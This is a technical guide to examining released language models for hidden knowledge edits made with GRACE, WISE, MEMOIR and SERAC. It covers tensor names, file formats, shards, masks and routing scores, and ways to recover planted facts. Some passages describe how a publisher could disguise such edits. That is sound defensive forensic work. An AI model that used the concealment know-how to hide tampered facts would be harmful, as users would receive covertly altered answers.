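Saving the outer GRACE object instead of the model inside it produces a longer list of names, but the codebook keys are still missing. In the current code, every name from the model gets an extra "model." at the front, and the edited layer's feed-forward block appears a second time under "edit_module".

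A publisher who wants the edit to work for other people has to save the keys and radii deliberately and supply code that uses them. The publisher could give the saved tensors any names, but their shapes are harder to disguise. For a codebook of $n$ entries on this matrix, the examiner should look for an $n \times 11{,}008$ tensor, an $n \times 4{,}096$ tensor and a list of $n$ positive numbers. The two widths match the input and output of one matrix in the base model, so they show which kind of layer the codebook belongs to. A codebook can also belong to a matrix other than a value matrix. Hartvigsen and colleagues edited the first feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 XL's thirty-sixth layer, where the key has 1,600 numbers and the value 6,400.

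### Two names for one tensor

The names ending in "down_proj.weight" and "down_proj.layer.weight" refer to the same block of memory. File formats handle this sharing differently, which can affect what an examiner sees.

PyTorch's own saving function writes the block once and records that both names point to it, so the file is smaller than the sum of the listed tensors. Safetensors can't represent this sharing, and its basic saving function rejects tensors that share memory. Its function for saving whole models drops one of the names, normally keeping the alphabetically first. Here it would keep "down_proj.layer.weight" and drop "down_proj.weight", so the release would seem to lack a base tensor. The function also writes the dropped name and the one it kept into the header's metadata table, where the entry is easy to find and comes close to describing the wrapper.

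The Transformers library's save_pretrained has generally stopped with an error when tensors share memory in a way the model's design does not specify. The simplest workaround is to copy one of the two tensors, and the saved file then contains all 294 names and three full copies of the matrix. The same edit can therefore produce files with different name counts and sizes, so the examiner should compare content hashes before drawing conclusions from those differences.

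### Checkpoints and logs from the original code

The original repository, published by Hartvigsen and colleagues, has a "ckpts" folder for edited models, which users can choose to save. The experiment script writes the model's state dict to "model.pt" and the experiment's settings to "config.yaml". If the original adapter stores its keys as plain attributes, as EasyEdit's adaptation does, its checkpoints lack the keys too. The settings file is itself useful evidence because it contains the editor's name.

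In the published script, the saving step calls the folder's path as if it were a function. If the path is an ordinary string, the script fails with an error before it writes the model. Anyone who has distributed a checkpoint from this script has probably changed that step, and may also have changed what it saves.

The logs could contain more information about the edits than the checkpoint does. For each edit, the script records the input text, its label and whatever the editor logs, which in EasyEdit's version is the chosen row and the total number of rows. The script sends this record to the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases if the user has enabled it, and otherwise prints it. A public project page or a forgotten log file could therefore contain every edit in plain text, even if the weight file has no keys. Both are worth searching for under the publisher's account name.

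### What a pickled model keeps

A pickle of the whole edited model contains the keys, values, radii and labels. It also contains the editor's configuration, including the name of the edited layer, the initial radius, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the rule for which tokens to replace. The pickle's imports include the class name GRACEAdapter. The values are also easy to identify because EasyEdit freezes every existing parameter before editing, which leaves them as the only trainable tensor.

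The sizes below are for a codebook of 1,000 entries on one value matrix of Llama 2 7B, with two bytes per number.

| Item | Numbers | Size | In a state dict | In a pickled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 11,008,000 | 22.0 MB | no | yes |
| Values | 4,096,000 | 8.2 MB | yes | yes |
| Radii | 1,000 | 2 kB | no | yes |
| Separate copy of the matrix | 45,088,768 | 90.2 MB | yes | yes |

The codebook takes up about 30.2 MB, or 0.22 per cent of the base model's tensor data. The copy of the layer, which the model doesn't use when it runs, takes up three times as much space. A codebook with a single entry takes up about 30 kB.

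The actual figures may be a little larger, because EasyEdit creates randomly initialized values in PyTorch's default type. This is normally float32, in which case the values take 16.4 MB. A float32 tensor in an otherwise float16 model is a small clue to how the editor was set up.

EasyEdit appends each new entry to the end of the codebook, so the rows are in order of creation. A radius equal to the initial one suggests that an entry has had no conflict with its neighbours. When EasyEdit splits two entries, it makes the older radius 0.00001 smaller than the newer one. Two radii that differ by this amount, with keys twice the newer radius apart, therefore indicate two nearby prompts with conflicting answers, provided that no later edit has changed the radii.

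### Decoding the labels

In a pickled EasyEdit model, each label is a list of integers, one for each token of the prompt and the new answer. The prompt positions contain −100, a standard value that the training software ignores, and the rest contain the new answer's token IDs. An examiner can read the answer by removing the −100s and decoding the remaining IDs with the release's tokenizer.

If the label for the prime minister edit has nine −100s, the prompt had nine tokens, including the marker that Llama 2 places at the start of a text. The label would read "Keir Starmer" but doesn't contain the prompt, so the question could have been about the prime minister, the Labour leader or the MP for a London constituency. Padding also gets the code −100 and would inflate the count, but a single prompt doesn't normally need padding.

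An entry's label comes from the edit that created it, and EasyEdit doesn't update the label when a later edit expands the entry. It decides whether two labels match by comparing the averages of their integers, including the −100s. For an answer with the single token code 5,000, the average is 410 after a nine-token prompt and about 364 after a ten-token prompt, so EasyEdit treats these as different answers and splits the entries. Rewordings of different lengths therefore tend to get their own entries, and EasyEdit codebooks are probably larger than the 2023 results would suggest. More rarely, two different answers have the same average, for example if they contain the same two tokens in reverse order. A later edit can then retrain the value while the old label remains, so it is wise to check a decoded label against the value's actual effect.

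### Testing candidate prompts against the keys

An examiner can use a key to confirm a guess at the edited prompt, though the key can't be decoded the way a label can. The examiner runs the candidate prompt through the unmodified base model, captures the activation that enters the edited matrix at the prompt's last token, and measures its distance to every key. Later tokens can't influence this activation in a model such as Llama, so the examiner doesn't need to know the answer. An exact match should give a distance close to zero, but it may not be exactly zero because different hardware and number types round differently.

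The tokens have to be the same as those in the edit, because a chat template, a missing start marker or an extra space changes the activation. The label narrows the search, since only prompts with the right number of tokens can match exactly, and the decoded answer suggests subjects. If the decoded answer is "Keir Starmer", the examiner might write a few hundred questions about British politics. It also helps to measure the distances from some unrelated prompts, to see what distance is ordinary at that layer.

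An examiner can use the radius to identify further prompts. The published algorithm expands a radius by adding $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$, but EasyEdit's "coverage" setting sets the radius to the distance between the key and the new edit's activation. If the distance between a candidate prompt's activation and a key matches the stored radius to several digits, that prompt very likely caused the expansion. The "moving_average" setting instead moves the key halfway towards the new activation. After one such move, the key matches neither prompt's activation, and both activations lie at half the stored radius from it, so an examiner who looks only for distances near zero would miss them.

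The closest thing to a published test of this method is an experiment by Hartvigsen and colleagues on how well edits carry over to new wordings. They edited T5 using a stream of 1,000 questions. After each edit, they passed a separate set of rewordings through the model and recorded which key's radius, if any, each one fell within. With an initial radius of 0.1, the codebook grew to 547 entries, and 60 per cent of the rewordings eventually fell within a key's radius. For those rewordings, the key usually led to the right answer.

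The result is encouraging for an examiner with the right fact but the wrong wording, although the experimenters knew which facts they had edited and an examiner has to guess them. The other 40 per cent of the rewordings fell outside every radius, so a miss doesn't rule out a fact. The examiner can partly make up for this by first ranking candidates by distance, whether or not they fall within a radius, and then rewording the closest ones. How well this ranking works on a model the size of Llama 2 7B is an open question.

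### Inserting the values

The examiner can also run the base model on a prompt, replace the chosen layer's output with one of the stored values, and observe the answer. This is the only one of the three methods that works on an ordinary state dict, which has no labels or keys. Testing every row of a 1,000-row codebook takes 1,000 short runs per prompt.

The choice of prompt matters because gradient descent trained the value in the context of one particular question, and the model's later layers can still use information from that question's other tokens. If the examiner inserts the value for "Keir Starmer" after "The capital of France is", the model might produce the name, part of it or something incoherent. It helps to try several neutral prompts, look for an answer that recurs, and then try questions for which that answer would be plausible.

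The insertion should follow the editor's replacement rule. EasyEdit can replace the output at the last prompt token or at all tokens. Its "replace_prompt" setting replaces the output at every prompt token except the last. A pickled configuration shows which rule was used. An examiner who has only a state dict has to try each rule separately.

A single value can influence a long answer. On the biography task, Hartvigsen and colleagues reduced the model's perplexity on the corrected sentences from 132.7 to 7.14 (lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability). This doesn't show that the values would produce those sentences if inserted after an unrelated prompt. The researchers say a user can inspect the codebook to see which predictions come from each value, and they present this as an advantage over editors that change the weights. They report no experiment that recovers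 unknown edits from the values alone.

### Recovering a prompt from its key

Calculating the prompt from the key would be better than guessing it. Whether this is practical depends on how many positions the file stores activations for.

If the activations at every position are available, the examiner can recover the prompt one token at a time. In a model such as Llama, the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The examiner tries each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens in the first unknown position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. A nine-token prompt that begins with a known marker needs at most 8 × 32,000 = 256,000 trials, which one GPU can easily run.

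A GRACE key normally contains only the activation at the last position, so the examiner can't confirm the first token before choosing the rest. The eight unknown tokens allow about $10^{36}$ combinations. A proof that different prompts always produce different activations would make a match more convincing, but it wouldn't shorten this search. The examiner could instead start with a prompt whose activation is close to the key and change one word at a time to reduce the distance. This might work well for short factual questions, because similar prompts often have similar activations, but it isn't guaranteed to find the original prompt.

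For the first edit, EasyEdit's code accidentally stores the key (the last position's activation) as a view instead of a copy, so the key shares memory with the larger tensor that holds the activations for all positions. When PyTorch pickles a view, it writes the entire underlying block of memory. A model pickled after exactly one edit should therefore contain the activations for every token of the prompt and the answer, even though the key appears to have only 11,008 numbers.

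For a prompt of nine tokens and an answer of three, the block would hold 132,096 numbers, and the key would start after the first 88,064. The examiner can compare the size of the stored block with the size of the key without running the model. When a second edit adds a row, PyTorch copies only the keys into a new block, so the other positions are lost. Safetensors writes only the numbers that belong to the tensor, so the exception doesn't apply there either. This follows from how the code and PyTorch's saving function work, but an examiner should confirm it on a real file before relying on it in an investigation. The exception could matter in practice because planting one false fact takes only one edit.

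### Two faults that can spoil a test

The simplest way to test a pickled model is to load it and ask it questions. Two faults in EasyEdit's adapter can make the answers misleading, and one of the faults can also alter the evidence.

During an edit, the adapter stores the position of the last token in the edit's prompt, and it doesn't reset this position afterwards. If that prompt had nine tokens and the examiner then runs one with twelve, the adapter compares the activation at the ninth token with the keys. The correct question may then fail to match its key, and the examiner may conclude that the edit doesn't work. The outer GRACE object resets the position when its own "generate" function starts, but a direct call to the model doesn't. In the current code, setting "key_id" to −1 before each prompt avoids the problem.

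The adapter can also change the codebook while the model is answering a prompt. It adds, expands or splits entries whenever its step counter, "iter", is zero, without checking whether an edit is in progress. A normal edit of 100 steps leaves the counter at 99, so later prompts don't change the codebook. But if the edit had only one step, or the program stopped during the first step, the counter stays at zero. An ordinary prompt can then add an entry with the label of the last edit and an untrained value.

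An examiner who rebuilds an adapter from recovered keys and values is particularly likely to run into this fault. A new adapter has no step counter, so the first lookup fails with an error, and the examiner is likely to fix that by setting the counter to zero, which causes the fault. Any other number prevents it. It is safer still to work on a copy, hash the codebook before and after each test, and calculate the distances in a separate program that only reads the keys.

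## WISE side memories: finding the copied matrix and reading its changes

WISE writes all its edits into a copy of a feed-forward value matrix, whereas GRACE gives each edit, or each small group of edits, its own row of numbers. Hundreds of facts share the same entries in the WISE copy, so an examiner can't count the edits or read them one at a time. But with the copy and the original matrix, the examiner can calculate the score that WISE uses to decide whether an edit applies to any given prompt. An ordinary GRACE file doesn't allow this because it lacks the keys.

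### Training the side memory

Suppose a publisher uses WISE to make Llama 2 7B name Keir Starmer as prime minister. WISE copies the value matrix $W_v$ of one layer. The copy, $W_{v'}$, is the side memory, and the original is the main memory. For Llama 2 and Mistral, Wang and colleagues used the matrix "model.layers[27].mlp.down_proj.weight", in the twenty-eighth of 32 layers. Layer 26 also worked well, but the first two layers and the last did not work well.

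Training changes only some of the copy's entries. WISE draws a random mask $M$, an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the matrix, in which a share $\rho$ of the entries are ones. Each training step calculates the gradient $g$ and applies

$$W_{v'} \leftarrow W_{v'} - \eta\,(M \odot g)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Wherever the mask has a zero, the copy keeps its original value.

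WISE divides the edits into $k$ groups, called shards, and trains each on its own copy of the matrix with its own mask. The main experiments used two shards and $\rho = 0.2$. Wang and colleagues concluded that a fifth of the matrix can hold at least 500 edits, so two shards were enough for 1,000 edits.

The training loss has two parts. One makes the new answer more probable. The other trains the routing score, which for an input $x$ is

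$$\Delta_{\text{act}}(x) = \left\lVert \mathcal{A}(x)\,(W_{v'} - W_v) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the activation that enters the value matrix, written $a$ earlier. The score is the distance between the outputs of the two memories. It is zero for every input while the copy is unchanged, and training has to make it large for edited prompts $x_e$ and keep it small for unrelated texts $x_i$. WISE uses a margin loss for this:

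$$L_a = \max(0, \Delta_{\text{act}}(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta_{\text{act}}(x_e)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (\Delta_{\text{act}}(x_e) - \Delta_{\text{act}}(x_i))\big)$$

with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$. If an edit scores 18 and an unrelated text scores 9, the three terms are 4, 2 and 1, and the loss is 7. Once the edit scores at least 20 and the unrelated text at most 5, all three terms are zero.

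WISE also stores a threshold $\epsilon$, the smallest score of any edited prompt so far. The finished model uses the side memory if an input's score is greater than $\epsilon$ and the main memory otherwise. The published algorithm updates $\epsilon$ after each edit, before it merges the shards. Merging changes the side memory, so an edited prompt's score in the final model can differ from the score that WISE recorded and may fall below $\epsilon$.

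### Merging the shards, or keeping several memories

WISE combines the shards with Ties-Merge, a published method for merging models. It first subtracts the main memory from each trained copy, which gives a matrix of shifts for each shard. It then works in three steps:

1. Trim: set the smallest shifts in each matrix to zero.
2. Elect a sign: decide for each entry whether the merged shift should be positive or negative.
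3. Average: take the mean of the shifts that have the elected sign.

If two shards shift an entry by +0.03 and +0.01, the merged shift is +0.02. If the shifts are +0.03 and −0.01, the merge keeps only the positive one, so the merged shift is +0.03. Wang and colleagues list a merging weight of 0.5 for each shard, so an entry that only one shard changed keeps either its full shift or half of it, depending on whether the software rescales the weights. WISE then adds the merged shifts to the main memory, which gives the final side memory.

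This version is called WISE-Merge and has one side memory, however many edits it contains. WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories. For each input, it scores every memory and compares the highest score with the threshold. Each extra memory adds another full matrix to the release.

### Finding the copy in a release

The extra matrix has 11,008 × 4,096 entries, or 45.1 million, which is 0.67 per cent of the parameters of Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues give 0.64 per cent because they rounded the model up to 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, three side memories would take 270.5 MB.

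PyTorch stores this matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, and Llama 2 7B has 32 matrices of that shape, one per layer. To find the one that WISE copied, the examiner can compare the extra tensor with each of them and count the entries that are exactly equal. In the main WISE setting, at least 64 per cent should match for the right layer, while only a tiny share would match by coincidence for any other. Comparing a few thousand randomly chosen positions is enough. The examiner may also want to try the transposed matrix, and matrices other than the value matrix. Wang and colleagues also edited GPT-J, for which they list a target called "c_fc", a name that usually belongs to the first feed-forward matrix.

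The names in the file may not show which matrix is the main memory and which is the side memory. A wrapper could keep the main memory under a new name and put the side memory where the standard loader expects the original. The examiner should compare both with the base model's matrix and treat the exact match as the main memory.

Other software also copies matrices. Training code sometimes keeps a running average of the weights, and a mixture-of-experts model can start its experts as copies of a feed-forward block. In both cases, further training usually changes nearly all the entries. A copy that exactly matches the original in most entries and differs only at randomly scattered positions is much more specific to masked training.

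A publisher could also save only the shifts, since the program can add them to the main memory when it starts. The extra tensor would then contain at least 64 per cent zeros and would probably have almost no correlation with any base matrix, so the search for near-copies would miss it. The publisher could reduce the size further, to about 38 MB, by storing one bit per position to mark the changed entries and a list of the 16.2 million shifts. Neither array would have the shape of a matrix in the model. The examiner should therefore also check whether any large added tensor has many exact zeros, and whether the number of ones in a bit array equals the length of another array.

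### What the subtraction should show

The masks predict how many entries will differ. If each of $k$ masks covers a share $\rho$ of the matrix, and the software draws them independently, the share that at least one mask covers is

$$1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

With two masks at 0.2, the share of entries in at least one mask is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or about 16.2 million entries. About 1.8 million entries (0.2² = 4 per cent) are in both masks, 32 per cent are in only one, and the remaining 64 per cent can't change. Chance would normally move the total by only a few thousand entries, so a measured share very close to 36.0 per cent would be hard to explain any other way.

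Wang and colleagues also tried other settings and compared masks that overlap by chance with masks that don't overlap. The overlapping masks gave slightly better edits. The table shows the largest share of entries that could differ for each setting and mask type. They tested both mask types in the last four rows but only overlapping masks in the first, so the first row's figure for non-overlapping masks is only a calculation.

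| Masks | Share per mask | Random masks | Masks without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 36.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 51.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 69.9% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 67.2% | 100% |

The share also depends on whether a long series of edits reuses its masks. The published algorithm draws $k$ masks at the start, but Wang and colleagues suggest adding new ones when those are full. At 500 edits per mask, 3,000 edits would need six masks and could change up to 73.8 per cent of the entries. This is close to the 75 per cent from two masks at 0.5, and even a single edit can change most of the entries in its mask, so the share alone can't identify the settings or the number of edits.

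The positions of the changed entries provide another check. In the main setting, about 1,475 of the 4,096 entries in a column should differ, with a standard deviation of about 31, and the pattern should be equally random along the rows. MEMIT changes nearly every entry of the matrix, and the rank of its change is at most the number of facts edited. WISE's mask breaks up any low-rank structure, so a high-rank difference is consistent with WISE.

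If a publisher saved the shards before merging them, there are two extra matrices, each with up to 20 per cent of its entries changed. Separate shards are more useful to an examiner than the merged matrix, because each shows its own mask and contains only its half of the edits.

### Trimming, precision and the optimizer

The 36 per cent is a maximum, because trimming can remove changes. If trimming keeps the largest shifts in up to 20 per cent of each shard's entries, it removes nothing, because the mask had already limited the changes to 20 per cent. If it keeps 10 per cent, it removes about half of each shard's shifts. The merged matrix then differs in about 19 per cent of its entries, or 8.6 million, provided that the largest shifts fall in unrelated places in the two shards. When Wang and colleagues tested a merging method that randomly deletes shifts before applying the steps of Ties-Merge,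 the edits became considerably less reliable, so a publisher who wants the edits to work has a reason not to trim heavily.

Low precision can also hide changes. For a weight near 0.02, the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.000015 in float16 and about 0.00012 in bfloat16. A shift of less than half the gap disappears when the software rounds the result. The same edit can therefore leave fewer changed entries in a bfloat16 file than in a float16 file.

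Rounding can have the opposite effect if the two memories have different numeric types, because entries may differ slightly even where the mask had a zero. As in the comparison with the base model, the examiner should first convert the more precise matrix to the less precise type. If the side memory is quantized, every entry may differ, so the examiner has to look for a group of unusually large differences.

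Wang and colleagues trained the side memory with plain stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 1.0. This optimizer leaves an entry unchanged if its masked gradient is always zero. Adam, a common alternative, does the same if it is restarted for each shard, but its early steps tend to be similar in size for all the entries it changes, so the shifts would be more uniform. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would change nearly all entries if the optimizer applied it after the mask, but those outside the masks would shrink by the same factor. Dividing the side memory by the main memory would then give the same ratio in most positions.

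Plain gradient descent leaves another trace that might be useful if the side memory contains only a few edits. The layers before the side memory are frozen, so each training token's activation stays the same during training. Every update is a sum of products of these activations and the corresponding output errors, so without the mask, the total change would have rank at most the number of different training tokens. WISE trains each edit with ten random prefixes of ten tokens and with unrelated text, which would mean a few hundred tokens for one short edit. An examiner could try to fill in the masked entries by looking for a matrix of about that rank that fits the visible ones. It's an open question whether this works on a real side memory. With hundreds of edits, there would be too many training tokens for the rank to be informative.

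### Searching for edited topics

The routing score gives the examiner a practical way to search for edits. It needs the base model, the side memory and a list of candidate prompts:

1. Subtract the main memory from the side memory once and keep the result.
2. Run each prompt through the unmodified base model and save the activation that enters the edited matrix.
3. Multiply the activation by the difference and take the length of the resulting vector.
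4. Rank the prompts by this score, along with a few thousand ordinary prompts for comparison.
5. Run the highest-scoring prompts twice, once with each memory, and compare the answers.

The multiplication takes less than one per cent of the computation needed to run the model, so an examiner with one GPU can test a hundred thousand short questions. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all unrelated prompts scored below 10 after 1,000 question-answering edits, and below 20 after 600 edits to long biographies. The router sent the edited prompts, and rewordings it had not seen in training, to the side memory. The examiner therefore doesn't need the exact words of the edit, unlike with a GRACE key. A list of questions about heads of government could reveal the Starmer edit even if the publisher had phrased it differently.

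Each token in a prompt has its own activation and so its own score. The software has to combine these scores into one, for example by taking the mean or the maximum, but the formula doesn't specify how. An examiner who doesn't have the release's code should record the score at every token. This can also show which word raises the score.

A high score is a reason to test a prompt, but it doesn't prove that somebody edited that fact. The side memory may also respond to the form of a question, so if the edits include many questions like "Which language is this magazine written in?", the score may be high even for magazines that nobody edited. To check for this, the examiner can change one part of the prompt at a time. If the question about the British prime minister scores much higher than the same question about Canada, Japan and Norway, the edit probably concerns Britain. If all four score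 highly, the examiner should look at the answers before drawing a conclusion.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with WISE-Retrieve. After 3,000 edits from one dataset, the side memory with the highest score contained the relevant edit only about 60 per cent of the time. They attributed this to similar edits being stored in different memories. When they added a training penalty for responding to edits from earlier shards, the figure rose to nearly 88 per cent. An examiner of a WISE-Retrieve release should therefore run a suspicious prompt with every side memory, not just the highest-scoring one.

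The difference matrix can also suggest topics when the examiner has no good list of candidates. A singular value decomposition finds the input directions that the matrix amplifies most and the output direction paired with each. The examiner can search a large sample of ordinary text for passages whose activations point in those input directions. Multiplying the output directions by the model's output matrix may show which tokens they make more likely, although the remaining layers can change that effect. Both methods are speculative, and with many edits the main directions are likely to mix several facts.

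### If the threshold is missing

The threshold is a single number, so it is easy to lose. Without it, the examiner can still calculate every routing score, rank the prompts, and run the model with the side memory switched on for all of them. The answers will show what the side memory contains, but not which prompts the release would send there. The missing threshold matters most for rewordings and neighbouring questions with middling scores. A release with a threshold of 8 might give the edited answer to such a question, while one with a threshold of 18 would give the original answer.

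The examiner can estimate the threshold $\epsilon$ but can't recover it exactly. Since $\epsilon$ is the lowest score among the edits, the lowest score among confirmed edits gives an approximate upper limit. Training aims for a score of $\beta = 20$, but some edits may fall short, so $\beta$ is not a safe substitute for $\epsilon$. Reporting results for a range of thresholds is better.

The threshold may also be in a settings file, in the metadata table of a safetensors file, or directly in the Python code. Code that implements WISE's router has to compare a value with the threshold, so finding that comparison should lead the examiner to the number.

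### Tensor names in EasyEdit's version

Wang and colleagues include WISE in EasyEdit, in the folder "easyeditor/models/wise". The package exports the function "apply_wise_to_model" and the settings class "WISEHyperParams". A pickle that includes the settings should list this class among its imports. In the demonstration copy of EasyEdit on Hugging Face, the WISE folder dates from 2 June 2024, so a checkpoint saved before then is unlikely to contain an edit from that version.

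The tensor names in a saved WISE model remain unverified, as do the list of what the adapter registers with PyTorch and the contents of the file its own save routine writes. An examiner can search for the likely names "new_weight", "memory_weight" and "original_layer", but their absence doesn't rule out WISE.

PyTorch saves WISE side memories by the same rules as a GRACE codebook. A state dict includes a side memory registered as a trainable parameter, but omits side memories kept in a Python list (a particular risk with WISE-Retrieve) and a threshold stored as an ordinary number. It could therefore contain the edited matrix without the threshold that controls its use, or only a spare copy of the original matrix.

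The examiner can settle these questions for a particular version of EasyEdit by making one test edit on a small model. Comparing the names in the state dict before and after the edit shows what the adapter registers. Saving the model by each available method and listing the contents of the files shows what each method keeps. This should take less than an hour, and it also gives the examiner a reference file to compare with the suspicious release.

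### MEMOIR and later side memories

An editor that copies a value matrix and trains all of the copy would leave a near-copy like WISE's, but without the large share of exactly equal entries. The routing search would work in the same way if the editor also chooses between memories by the difference in their outputs. Some later editors have a different design. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, add a matrix that starts with zeros and keep the original layer active for every input. For an edited prompt, the layer's output is

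$$W_0\,a + W_m\,(m \odot a)$$

where $W_0$ is the original value matrix, $W_m$ is the added matrix (the residual memory) and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones for that particular edit. For an unrelated prompt, the second term disappears.

MEMOIR's residual memory has the same shape as a base matrix but isn't correlated with it, so the examiner has to find it by its shape and its zeros. The zeros are also arranged differently from WISE's, because MEMOIR's mask selects whole columns, 4,096 out of 14,336 in the version for Llama 3 8B. After one edit, the other 10,240 columns should still be entirely zero, and the selected columns can contain up to 16.8 million non-zero numbers. If the masks were independent, about 500 columns would still be empty after ten edits, and probably none after about 30. Similar prompts share many columns, so real edits would fill the matrix more slowly.

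MEMOIR also needs a stored mask for each edit, and these masks give an examiner more information than a WISE threshold does. To choose a mask's columns, MEMOIR averages the prompt's activations over its tokens, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and selects the 4,096 largest values. A fixed random permutation then maps these to other columns. For a new prompt, MEMOIR calculates a mask in the same way, finds the stored mask with the greatest overlap, and applies its edit if the overlap reaches a threshold $\tau$.

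A complete list of masks therefore shows how many edits somebody made. Each mask is easy to recognise because it has 14,336 positions and exactly 4,096 ones. A thousand masks take 1.8 MB at one bit per position, or 14.3 MB at one byte. Wang and colleagues tested MEMOIR with up to 15,000 edits, and a list that long would take 26.9 MB or 215 MB. The one-byte version would be larger than the residual memory, which takes 117 MB in a two-byte format.

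The masks also let the examiner test candidate prompts. The exact edited prompt should produce the stored mask, apart from rounding differences near the cut-off. Two unrelated masks would share about 29 per cent of their ones, and a reworded question's mask should share more than that with the stored mask without fully matching it. Once a candidate matches, the examiner can switch on only that edit's columns and read its answer separately from the others. Later edits may have altered some of those columns, so the answer can still contain traces of other facts.

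This search requires the permutation and the average activations as well as the masks. If the release lacks the permutation or the averages, the examiner can still count the edits but can't match them to prompts this way. If the release has only the residual memory, the examiner can rank prompts by the length of $W_m a$, as with WISE. The ranking would be less reliable, because MEMOIR doesn't train this length to separate edited prompts from unrelated ones.

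## SERAC and other editors that keep edits as text

SERAC stores each edit as a sentence that an examiner can read, whereas GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR store edits as numbers, from which the examiner has to recover a question or an answer. The difficulty with SERAC is finding the file, because the editor does not change the base model and a publisher can keep the edits separately from it.

### How SERAC answers a question

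In the running example from Mitchell and colleagues, the stored edit is the text "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a user asks a question $x$, the scope classifier $g$ gives every stored edit $z_i$ a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the question falls within that edit's scope. SERAC takes the edit with the highest score, $z_{i^*}$, and answers

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

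where $f$ is the base model and $h$ is the counterfactual model.

Suppose the store contains the Johnson edit and two others, and the user asks "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" If the scores are 0.91, 0.03 and 0.01, only the Johnson edit passes the 0.5 threshold. The counterfactual model then receives the edit and the question as a single text and should answer "UK". If the user asks which continent Mount Whillans is on, and no edit reaches the threshold, the base model answers as usual. The base model doesn't need to run for a question in scope. In the question-answering experiment, answering an in-scope question took 31 milliseconds, compared with 87 for the base model alone.

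Mitchell and colleagues built two kinds of classifier. The faster one turns the edit and the question into separate vectors (embeddings) and treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability that the edit applies. Under this formula, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$, so every edit has a fixed radius, much like a GRACE key, although an implementation may rescale the distance. The other classifier reads the edit and the question together, which is slower but more accurate.

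The stored text doesn't fully determine what the release will answer. On harder questions, such as those about implied facts, the classifier that uses less compute recognised 85.5 per cent of those in scope. The counterfactual model can also answer wrongly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, applied the Johnson edit and asked "Is it true that Boris Johnson is the Prime Minister of the UK?" SERAC answered "Boris Johnson". It also got all 512 similar yes-or-no questions wrong.

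They also found that after 1,024 edits, SERAC kept the base model's answer to only 33.1 per cent of unrelated questions about the edited subjects, probably because the classifier relied too heavily on the subject's name. The stored edits therefore show what somebody wanted to change, but other answers about the same subjects may have changed too.

### The four parts and their sizes

A working SERAC release needs:

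- the edit texts, such as question-and-answer pairs or lines that give a topic and a sentiment
- the scope classifier, with its tokenizer
- the counterfactual model, with its tokenizer
- code that scores each question and chooses which model answers.

For the classifier, Mitchell and colleagues always used distilbert-base-cased, a small public language model. Its architecture implies 65.2 million parameters. The counterfactual model depended on the task:

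| Task | Counterfactual model | Its parameters | Memory added by SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | t5-small | 60.5 million | 0.51 GB |
| Fact-checking | bert-base-uncased | 109.5 million | 0.74 GB |
| Chat | blenderbot_small-90M | about 90 million | 0.62 GB |

The two question-answering helpers together have 125.7 million parameters, or 1.9 per cent of Llama 2 7B's total. At four bytes per number they take 503 MB, close to the measured 0.51 GB. That is more than five times the size of a WISE side memory stored at two bytes per number, so they should be easy to notice in a file listing that includes them. People do run SERAC with a base model of this size, and the EasyEdit project page from zjunlp gives its GPU memory use on Llama 2 7B as 42 GB.

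The edits take almost no space. Mitchell and colleagues give a size of about 3 KB per edit, although the Johnson text has only 31 characters. Their figure probably includes a stored embedding, since one DistilBERT embedding has 768 numbers and takes 3,072 bytes. The classifier can recompute embeddings from the text, so they need not be stored, and a thousand edits of this length would then fit in 31 kB.

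One public implementation calls the counterfactual model "replacement" and the stored edits "cache_inputs" and "cache_labels", so these names are worth searching for. As with GRACE's labels, a state dict omits edits kept in ordinary Python lists, so the release may contain both helper models but none of the edits.

The counterfactual model also needs checking, because somebody could train a false answer directly into it without adding a line to the text store. A mismatch with the public t5-small is normal and doesn't prove tampering, since Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned their counterfactual model. An examiner can instead give the model a suspicious question together with an irrelevant edit, and compare its answer with that of the public t5-small.

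### When the base model matches perfectly

SERAC doesn't need the base model's weights, activations or gradients, so unlike GRACE, it doesn't wrap a layer or rename a tensor. When Llama 2 7B is used with SERAC, it still has its 291 tensors, every hash matches, and any signature on the base folder remains valid. If the edits and helper models are stored in a second repository or on a server, comparing the model folder with the original shows no difference.

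The separation also protects some users, because anyone who downloads only the base weights and loads them with standard software does not get the SERAC edit. *ManiEdit* (2026) criticises memory-based editors for tying a model to its external memory, which makes the model hard to move to another platform.

The same helpers can serve many base models. Mitchell and colleagues used one trained editor with T5 models of several sizes, and its success rate on the simpler question set stayed above 99 per cent. They warned that an adversary could edit a newly released chat model with almost no setup. This reuse can help an investigator, because two fine-tuned counterfactual models with the same hash probably have a common source, even if different accounts published them.

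### Notes that the base model reads

Chen and colleagues proposed their own editor, EREN, which keeps edits as short statements in a "notebook" and has no counterfactual model. The base model reads the notes itself:

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(T_{\text{rel}}(x, E)) = \text{“unanswerable”} \\ f(T_{\text{gen}}(x, E)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$E$ is the set of notes, five by default, that a search model retrieves for the question. $T_{\text{rel}}$ is the prompt for judging whether the notes are enough to answer the question, and $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the prompt for answering it based on them. If the notes are irrelevant, the base model answers without them.

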